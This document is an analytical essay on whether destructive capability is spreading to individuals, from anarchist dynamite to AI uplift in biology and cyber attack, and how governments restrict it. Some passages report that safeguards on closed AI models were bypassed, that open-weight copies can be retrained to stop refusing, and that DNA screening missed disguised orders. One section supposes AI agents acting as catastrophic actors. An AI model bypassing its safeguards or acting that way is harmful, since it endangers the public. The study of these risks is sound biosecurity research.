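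Russia was the great exception. Political killers murdered about 4,000 people there in 1906 and 1907, and the historian Anna Geifman attributes at least half of these deaths to anarchists. Anarchist terrorism began in Russia only with the revolution of 1905, when central authority temporarily collapsed, although dynamite had been available long before then and revolutionaries had killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881. In Barcelona, gunmen working for employers and for the labour movement killed over 700 people between 1919 and 1923, while the authorities sided with the employers. In both places, the worst violence came after the state had lost control or taken sides. This suggests that widely available weapons make a breakdown of order much bloodier, but not that they cause it.

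The period also shows that mass terror doesn't depend on a new weapon. Randall Law, who introduces the reviews of Cronin's book, objects that the history she relies on leaves out the largest terrorist campaign of the 19th century. After the American Civil War, the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists terrorised Black Americans, and public officials took part.

### How governments learned to police it

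Governments first tried to control explosives. In 1883 Britain passed a law against their criminal use, and Germany, Austria and Belgium followed within three years. At least 13 countries later passed laws aimed at anarchist violence, with heavy penalties for incitement or for belonging to an anarchist group.

The murder of Elisabeth led governments to cooperate. Italy called an international conference less than three weeks after her death (Deflem 2005). It met in Rome in November and December 1898, and Jensen describes it as the first international gathering held to combat terrorism. The French ambassador thought its final agreement was worthless, and governments ignored parts of it. But police chiefs held two secret meetings of their own and agreed to share information. According to Liang (1980), in *International Cooperation of Political Police in Europe, 1815–1914*, the conference provided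 for a central office in each of the 19 participating countries to collect information on anarchists and pass it to the others. It also encouraged police forces to adopt a standard way of describing faces, at a time when few countries required passports and fingerprinting was not yet common.

In 1904, ten states signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg that set rules for expelling anarchists and for direct communication between police forces. Britain, France, Italy and the United States stayed out. The United States had no national police force to carry out the agreement, and Italy worried that other countries would send thousands of its anarchists home. The First World War destroyed most of the arrangement, and a permanent body for international police cooperation, the forerunner of Interpol, came only in the 1920s.

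States also improved their own policing. Italy sent officers to recruit informers among Italian emigrants in Europe and the Americas. The Italian police failed to find the people who planted fatal bombs outside the parliament in the 1890s, but in 1906 they found three bombs near a railway line before the king's train was due to pass. The US Secret Service took over full-time protection of the president in 1902, the year after McKinley's murder.

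Some of this work backfired. In 1902, an Italian police officer in London paid an anarchist informer, who used the money to buy a revolver and fired three shots at the king of Belgium. In Barcelona, Joan Rull took police money to help find bombs that he was planting himself.

Researchers disagree about why the attacks declined. Hammes, following Cronin, says regulating explosives reduced bombings in Europe, while the United States didn't regulate them and had 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934. Jensen gives more weight to politics. After 1900, the Italian politician Giovanni Giolitti allowed unions and strikes, which gave workers another way to press their demands. He also persuaded much of the public to see assassins as disturbed criminals instead of rebels. Spain tortured prisoners and executed a well-known anarchist educator, and attacks there continued. Italy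 and Spain had both passed special laws against anarchists in the 1890s, so the contrast favours Jensen's explanation, although Spain was also poorer and had weaker police.

Jensen's explanation matters for universal unilateralism because such reforms reduce the number of people who want to attack but can't reduce it to zero. A large reduction was enough for a government facing dynamite.

### Rifles and civil war

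The Soviet army adopted the AK-47 in the late 1940s, and Stalin kept the rifle secret even from his allies. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used it to win friends and earn money abroad. Within a few years, factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it, and dealers sold large numbers on the black market. States therefore drove much of the rifle's spread, often to help rebels fighting a rival's government.

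The rifle was light, reliable and easy to use, so a poorly trained fighter could match a soldier at close range. Cronin links this to a rise in the share of civil wars that rebels won, from 34.9 per cent between 1900 and 1949 to 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin cautions that the rifle was only one cause. The later period also includes many wars against European empires that were losing the will to fight, and the Cold War gave rebels foreign money and training.

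The violence was far greater than the anarchists'. Cronin repeats an estimate that Kalashnikov-type rifles kill a quarter of a million people a year, though nobody keeps records that would confirm this. Some states did collapse. After rebels overthrew Somalia's government in 1991, armed clans fought over the capital for years. That comes close to Hobbes's state of nature, though the war was between organised groups rather than of each person against every other.

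But in Switzerland and Finland, many households own guns and the state has remained secure. The difference seems to be whether people trust the government and whether it can enforce its laws. A rifle also gives one person little power against a working state. To defeat an army, rebels need thousands of people who will cooperate, and therefore leaders, discipline and supplies. Rebels who win usually set up another government. A weapon that lets one person destroy a state without followers would remove this tendency for order to return.

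### Commercial drones

Small drones are a purer case of open innovation because companies developed them for photographers and hobbyists. In 2011, the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate from Massachusetts who planned to attack the Pentagon with explosives carried by remote-controlled model aircraft. Organised groups have been more successful. Between 2015 and 2017, according to Hammes, Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine used small drones to set fire to four ammunition depots, destroying a huge quantity of ammunition. In 2017, the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions against Iraqi forces within 24 hours and stopped nearly all their movement. Soldiers rarely hit the drones with rifle fire.

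The surprise was short-lived, and Iraqi forces retook Mosul from the Islamic State that July with American help. In Myanmar, modified commercial drones helped rebels overrun many army posts in 2023, but the army then bought its own drones and jamming equipment and regained some of the lost ground. Drones also helped Syrian rebels overthrow Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, but his army was demoralised and his foreign allies were busy elsewhere. The rebels quickly formed a new government.

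Some of the best-known attacks did not involve commercial drones. In 2019, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed an attack on a major Saudi oil plant, but the United States blamed Iran, and the Houthis' longer-range drones rely heavily on Iranian designs and parts. A state-backed armed group is a serious danger, but unlike a lone actor, it has a sponsor that can restrain it or face retaliation.

Breedlove, Kosal and colleagues warn in *Governance in an Emerging New World* that cheap drones and similar technologies empower small states and even individuals, narrowing their gap with powers such as the United States. That is true of individual battles, but states have gained too. Russia and Ukraine have each built far more drones than any armed group could. Deborah Avant, another reviewer in the roundtable, objects that Cronin's theory tends to treat the state as the source of order, although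 the same technologies also help governments harm people.

### Why nuclear weapons stayed in few hands

Nuclear weapons are the contrasting case, because they are far more destructive and far fewer actors have them. US President John F. Kennedy feared that they would spread. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25, and called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard".

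More than 60 years later, nine states have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The number of weapons has fallen since the Cold War, although that trend may be ending. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

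The scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium is the main reason no individual or terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon, and it also kept the bomb out of reach of many poorer countries. But it can't explain why Germany, Japan, Canada or Sweden has none, because all of them have had the money and expertise to build one. Japan has over 40 tonnes of separated plutonium from its civilian nuclear programme.

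Alliances explain much of that restraint. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, so they had less need for a bomb of their own, and the United States could put pressure on them. In the 1970s, it used its influence to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Most states that built a bomb after Kennedy's warning had a dangerous rival and no protector they fully trusted. China had fallen out with the Soviet Union, Israel had no formal defence treaty, and Pakistan had just lost a war to India. Sweden is an exception, since it gave up its programme while formally neutral.

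Treaties probably contributed less on their own, but they made restraint easier. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, so a government could hold back with less fear that its neighbours were secretly building a bomb. The treaty didn't bind the countries most determined to have one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of alliances, because many countries that kept their promise also had American protection.

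Kennedy's failed prediction is good evidence that people can stop a weapon from spreading even when experts expect it to spread. But two of the three causes, treaties and alliances, work only on governments. A lone actor signs no treaties and has no borders for an ally to defend. The third cause, scarcity, would stop him, but under universal unilateralism the weapon would have no scarce ingredient.

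### One attack and two decades of war

Nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001 and killed nearly 3,000 people. The official US inquiry estimated that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000. The hijackers had no advanced weapon of their own, and Jensen compares their box cutters to the anarchists' daggers and pistols.

The reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 did far more damage than the attacks themselves. Within days, the US Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible, and later presidents used this law to justify attacks on groups that had not existed in 2001. The United States and its allies fought in Afghanistan for 20 years and in 2003 invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the wars that followed directly killed more than 900,000 people, about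 300 times as many as died on 11 September.

Law and surveillance also changed. By the end of September 2001, the UN Security Council had ordered every member state to make financing terrorism a crime. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October amid further alarm over anthrax letters, gave American investigators much wider powers. The National Security Agency later secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress ended that programme only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it.

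Governments had overreacted to the anarchists in similar ways. Jensen notes that Bismarck in Germany and Francesco Crispi in Italy used the fear of anarchism to pass laws that they then turned against socialists, who did not support terrorism. He also compares Spain's torture of prisoners in 1897 with American abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. In his view, both damaged the governments' reputations and failed to end terrorism. Hammes writes that two decades of preparing for terrorist attacks left the United States with over-militarised police.

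The invasion of Iraq is the closest parallel to the preventive attacks that fearful states might launch under universal unilateralism. The US government argued that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to terrorists. Inspectors found no stockpiles. If a state would go to war over a mistaken suspicion, a credible rumour that someone could end the world might lead to something much worse.

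Order survived in the United States, and the state came out of the crisis with more power. In Iraq, the invasion destroyed the government, and the country fell into civil war. An account limited to the state under attack would miss Iraq's collapse.

### Pinker's case against the worry

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), argues that people greatly exaggerate the danger from terrorists with advanced technology. He notes that terrorism kills far fewer people than road accidents or ordinary murder. Cheap ways to kill strangers have long existed, yet hardly anyone uses them, which suggests that people with the will, skill and patience to do so are extremely rare. He also adopts the technology writer Kevin Kelly's argument that turning a more powerful technology into a weapon takes more people. A larger group is harder to keep secret and more likely to include someone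 who refuses or informs.

The first two points fit the history well. Fewer than five deaths a year is a small toll for an explosive that people could buy by the pound. Aum Shinrikyo's failures support the third point, as do the size and cost of nuclear weapons programmes.

But Kelly confuses the number of people needed to make a technology with the number needed to misuse it. It takes thousands of people to build an airliner, but 19 hijackers turned four of them into weapons on September 11, 2001. In March 2015, a single Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Factories also did the difficult work of making dynamite and the AK-47, so buyers needed little skill. Kelly's argument works for weapons that an attacker has to develop himself, but not for powerful products that anyone can buy or take over.

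Martin Rees disagrees with Pinker about the future more than the past. He has warned that the world will still have foolish people, and that they will be able to do harm globally. In 2002 he bet that biological terrorism or error would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020, and Pinker later took the other side. Rees would win if COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but the virus's origin is still disputed. Even a clear win for Pinker would be weak evidence about weapons that don't yet exist.

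### Adaptation and time

On one reading of this history, states adapt and often grow stronger. The anarchists wanted to abolish the state, but governments responded to their attacks by improving detective work, keeping files on suspects and building police contacts abroad. The United States expanded surveillance after al-Qaeda's attack. Drones gave a few armed groups a brief advantage until armies bought their own. Where order did collapse, as in Russia in 1905 or Somalia in 1991, the state was already weak or had lost much of its support. This reading favours Wittes and Blum's confidence in the state over Torres's pessimism.

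The other reading is that states had time to adapt only because they could survive any single attack. If a weapon could kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from its first successful use. Most of the reforms described here followed a failure. Italy built its network of informers after an anarchist shot the king, and Americans gave their president full-time protection after one was assassinated. The Italian police took about a decade to go from failing to solve bombings to finding bombs before they went off.

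States could also fail often and survive. Suppose the police had stopped 99 per cent of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data. About 13 bombs would still have exploded, and people would have called the policy a great success. If each of those bombs could have ended civilisation, a 90 per cent chance of surviving the whole series would have required the police to miss no more than about one in 12,000, a rate that no police force in this history came near.

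The two readings are compatible, since the first describes what happened and the second explains why it was possible. The second is the better guide to universal unilateralism, but it doesn't rule out learning before a catastrophe. Kennedy gave his warning before the spread he feared, and governments agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty without waiting for a nuclear war between new powers. But they had already seen Hiroshima, and they were dealing with a few dozen governments they could identify and bargain with. Weapons that become more destructive gradually would give some warning, because early attacks would kill many people without killing everyone. The least favourable case is a technology that goes from harmless to civilisation-ending in one step, as in Bostrom's story about Szilard. None of the weapons in this history did that while being cheap enough for anyone to buy.

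## Experiments and measurements: is destructive capability spreading?

Biological weapons have so far required great skill, unlike dynamite and the AK-47, which buyers could use with little. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that this is changing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his argument that a malicious but otherwise average person can now rent intelligence in the form of a powerful AI system. He thinks there may be many such people, and that if killing millions becomes easy, one of them will eventually do it.

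Amodei's argument depends on the premise that access spreads. Researchers can partly test that premise by measuring uplift, which is how much a tool increases a person's ability to do a harmful task. Most of their tests concern large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no LLMs. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

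The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Staff taught them safety rules but no techniques. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

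Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so (6.6 per cent), compared with four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. AI users lost confidence in their chatbots over the weeks, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

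The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who assessed samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

### Four successes against five

Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes to the internet group's five for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

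The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI cuts a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters, and the high end that it raises the chance from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. That increase is roughly the ten-point gain that Righetti, a co-author of the trial, used to define a "lab coach" in his risk model, though he had influenza and science graduates in mind. The trial is therefore consistent with AI being useless to novices or about as useful as he feared.

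After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all five tasks in one analysis. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86 per cent chance that the effect is positive. This is stronger evidence against a fivefold increase than for a small benefit.

Active Site made the work easier than a real attempt by providing the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and never asking anyone to join the steps into one project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could take years. They were also novices, and people with some training may be closer to doing harm and better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

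### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Aum Shinrikyo failed partly because it lacked tacit knowledge, and the lab trial may show that chatbots can't supply it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that the models often gave wrong advice. The researchers found this by going through the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the RAND think-tank.

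In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. Of these, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. If the other 31 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, the total would have been about 25. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been more capable. But it suggests that some of the failures came from the models' advice, which developers can improve, rather than from the novices' lab skills. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

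A repeat of Active Site's trial with newer models might find a larger effect, but no such laboratory trial had been completed and published by November 2026. These studies take months to run, and Active Site's results came out six months after the work ended, when stronger models were already on sale. There is little other laboratory evidence, and it is also old. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

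The AI developer Reflection has begun laboratory trials, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for a small exercise on paper. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, and one participant's score was far from the rest. The exercise also didn't test novices without either model, so it can't show how much the models helped.

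### Larger effects on paper

When the task is to write or analyse something, AI helps novices much more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

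Odds are easy to misread because the same odds ratio can mean very different increases in the success rate. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 34 per cent in the AI group. If half had succeeded, it would mean 82 per cent, well under twice the internet group's rate. The effect is large in either case.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a similar result from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, on which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet. It concludes that AI may help novices substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. This seems right, although the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures.

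Novices using an AI model don't get the full benefit of its abilities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a test of 322 hard questions about virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, novices with AI averaged 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Novices could close some of the gap between their scores and the models' by learning to ask better questions, even if the models didn't improve.

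Machines that do the hands-on laboratory work could spread capability further. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) on work that combines biology and software. The leading agents match or exceed human experts, and one wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA successfully. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) notes that people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals and repaired some of its faults, and that it worked only with DNA and RNA, not with living cells. Turner adds that the work doesn't establish that a novice could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous.

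AISI has reported a finding that sounds much more worrying than Active Site's. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that its internal studies show novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. AISI's independence from the developers is a reason to take this seriously, but the institute has withheld much of its evidence on laboratory work, so outsiders can't tell how many people took part, how hard the tasks were or how a group without AI would have done. That comparison matters because five people in Active Site's internet group also succeeded at hard tasks.

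### What Anthropic says about its own models

Developers test their models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. *CB Threat Models* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's policy, describes two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The higher level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

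Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections. If novices could do what the CB-1 definition describes, the premise about access would be much closer to true. But treating a model as having a capability is a precaution, and Anthropic has not shown novices making weapons. In its card for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, but says this is uncertain.

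Anthropic has been less sure about novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. In an earlier Anthropic exercise on paper, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with the company's Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of their plans was fully workable. These results suggest that AI is already useful to experts, who are a small group, but they provide little evidence about everyone else.

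Anthropic also defines the levels. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once meant helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a stricter threshold, and the change makes "not CB-2" in one card hard to compare with "not CB-2" in an earlier one.

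Outside checks are limited. MCNAIR reviewed the case that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is below CB-2, but it worked from the public evidence. It noted that the company depends on tests that need a lot of human labour, and the newest automated test it knew of for this level dated from May. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could do more. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its largest backers may be firms whose products it needs to judge.

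### Cheaper DNA and models anyone can download

Uplift studies measure what a tool does for the person who has it. Two other trends affect how many people have the tools.

Companies charged several dollars for each letter of a synthetic gene in the early 2000s and less than ten cents by the late 2010s. Kits for assembling and growing proteins and viruses now cost a few hundred dollars online, according to Hindustan Times. Many people can afford these materials, though sellers can refuse suspicious orders, and Homeland Security News Wire lists new American rules on buying synthetic DNA. Price is also no longer the main obstacle, since about 94 per cent of Active Site's participants failed to complete the core tasks even though they paid nothing for their materials.

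The other trend is the spread of open-weight models. Most leading models are closed. They run on the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse dangerous requests or ban a customer, although AISI has found a way round these protections in every system it has tested. When a model is open-weight, the developer publishes its numerical parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copies.

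The time that open-weight models take to catch up therefore roughly measures how long a dangerous ability stays behind a company's controls. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used an index that combines scores on many tests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months, and AISI, using outside data, estimates four to eight.

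A lag of four months is very short compared with the time nuclear weapons took to spread, and it gives governments little time to prepare once a closed model crosses a threshold. However, the lag in general ability may not match the lag in virology, and copying a model spreads only the knowledge needed for a weapon. Everyone who downloads it still needs a laboratory, materials and time.

### Cyber attack

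Computer attacks have no such physical bottleneck. An AI system can write the code, run it and correct its own mistakes, and a finished program costs nothing to copy.

AISI measures AI cyber capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. At the new rate, task length multiplies by nearly six each year, rather than by a little under three. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did better than the faster trend predicted, and AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump.

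The institute also tests models on simulated networks, where the attacker starts with some access. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI cautions that these results don't show how the models would perform against defended business systems.

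Cyber abilities are spreading almost as fast as general ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months. On this evidence, the premise that access spreads is closer to true for cyber attacks than for biological weapons.

Cyber attacks are a much more doubtful existential threat. Malware can copy itself, as a pathogen can, but it harms machines, and the people who depend on them usually survive to repair them. The NotPetya malware of 2017 began in Ukraine, reached companies around the world within hours and cost them billions of dollars. Most were working normally again within weeks or months. An attack that cut off electricity across a continent for a year could kill a very large number of people, and one that faked a nuclear launch might start a war. In both cases the deaths would depend on something besides the malware, such as a grid without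 spare parts or a government with missiles on alert. If Manheim is right that civilisation is becoming more fragile, such attacks matter more. But to be existential, the collapse would still have to be permanent, and knowledge of how to rebuild would survive in books and in people's heads.

### Could AI systems themselves be the actors?

Torres counts superintelligent machines among the agents who might press a doomsday button, and Sotos's formula applies to any actor with the means, human or not. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or released a pathogen. If AI agents did count as actors, it would be hard to say how many there were. Suppose a million copies of one model each had a one in ten million chance of triggering a catastrophe in a given year. The yearly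 risk would be almost 10 per cent if the copies behaved independently, but one in ten million if their shared training made them all behave alike. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they receive different instructions.

### From a finished task to a catastrophe

Making a virus in a laboratory is only part of making a weapon. Olvera notes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the steps come in sequence and all must work. If each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is less than 1 per cent. Active Site's trial covered only some of the steps, used a virus simpler than influenza, and did not cover deployment.

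If AI raised the chance of success at two of the seven steps to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise only from 0.8 to 2.5 per cent, but raising all seven would bring it to 48 per cent. The steps are not independent, because someone skilled or patient enough to finish the first few is more likely than average to finish the rest.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, dispute how hard the steps are. Writing with SecureBio colleagues with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so it would be unwise to rely on attackers being inexperienced. This is a sensible warning for planning against attacks, but the simplest route leads to a known pathogen, and no known pathogen has come close to killing everyone. A weapon capable of that would probably have to be novel.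 The CB-2 tests for novel weapons concern well-resourced teams, whereas universal unilateralism would require the same ability in ordinary people working alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to connect the laboratory results to the risk of a disaster. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before seeing Active Site's results, the median respondent expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The virologists overestimated the most, expecting 30 and 40 per cent respectively.

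Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical future trials. The median estimate was 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, and 1.3 per cent if half of the novices succeeded.

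These estimates are guesses about something nobody has measured, and the respondents had just misjudged the trial. They still suggest that experts expect risk to rise much more slowly than laboratory skill, because a tenfold rise in success, from 5 to 50 per cent, raised their estimate only about fourfold. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would kill about one in 80,000 of those now alive.

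## Restricting access, watching everyone and governing the world

If the means of killing huge numbers of people are spreading, governments could try to keep dangerous materials and knowledge from anyone who might misuse them. They could also watch for people preparing an attack, or create a world authority that makes every country do both. All three approaches aim to prevent attacks, since punishment would come too late.

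### Controlling materials

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is the main international law aimed at individuals and groups who want weapons of mass destruction. It forbids every state to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires every state to control the relevant materials at home and at its borders.

Nearly every government has accepted these duties on paper. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council, says that 185 of the 193 UN members have submitted a first report on their measures. But a government can list its laws without enforcing them, and some countries still lack the laws. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations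 have passed export-control legislation.

In 2025, the chair of the committee that oversees the resolution said full implementation "remains a long-term task", according to the United Nations. In mid-March 2026, the committee still had no chair for the year, and its group of experts had six members instead of nine. Security Council Report also says the United States wants the experts to work more freely, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. The committee must complete a full review of the resolution by December 2027.

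Nobody knows how many plots the resolution has prevented, because people who give up when they can't find a supplier usually leave no record. Its weakness is that buyers can go wherever controls are loosest, so one careless country can undo the work of the rest. If each of 193 states had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping its controls tight, the chance that all of them would do so is only 14 per cent.

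Private companies do some of the checking. According to UNODA, the delivery company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, screens shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. This can catch a known smuggler, but not a lone actor who has no record and so isn't on any of the lists.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. It has no inspectors, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation in The Hague that inspects chemical plants and oversaw the destruction of declared stockpiles. Negotiators spent years drafting a similar system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence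 secrets without catching cheats. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but did not explain how it would work.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could join it and then secretly run a huge weapons programme. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) cites an estimate that the Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tonnes of weaponised smallpox. An accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military site in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat.

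Inspectors would be less effective against a lone actor, since they mostly visit sites that governments declare, and a small private laboratory looks much like any other. They could still help by deterring state programmes, which train experts and create dangerous strains that someone might later steal.

### How much restriction would be enough?

Bostrom gives a reason to expect little from modest restrictions. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. He thinks the actual number may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Killing 15 per cent of humanity, his threshold for devastation, could therefore take anywhere from one attacker to over a thousand.

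Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the original number was enough and half that number is not. If every power of ten is equally likely, halving covers about 0.3 of a power of ten. That is 10 per cent of the possibilities when the uncertainty spans three powers of ten and 5 per cent when it spans six, which fits Bostrom's (2019) estimate. He was discussing halving the number of people with the motive, but the same reasoning applies to halving the number with access, provided the people who lose access are as dangerous as those who keep it.

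Halving access looked more valuable in Sotos's model, where it doubled the median survival time. Attempts in that model are so rare that one may or may not happen in a given decade. In Bostrom's example, so many people may want to use the weapon that halving access would still leave many who could.

Restriction is more useful when a technology is new. For the first few years, perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could use it, so vetting them more closely could noticeably reduce the risk while people prepare other protections. Bostrom also suggests tracking key equipment, making biotech suppliers check who their customers are, and improving protection for whistleblowers. The United States already vets people who handle listed pathogens, but Bostrom points out that someone it turns away can look for a country with laxer rules, and that such vetting still focuses on samples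 even though the greater danger increasingly comes from information.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse to sell the building blocks of a dangerous pathogen. They compare each order with a database of sequences of concern. If an order matches, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many of the largest companies do this voluntarily.

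An audit by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how easily screening can fail. With the FBI's approval, they sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 filled them. Although the fragments were harmless on their own and most buyers would lack the skill to use them, screening is meant to catch such orders.

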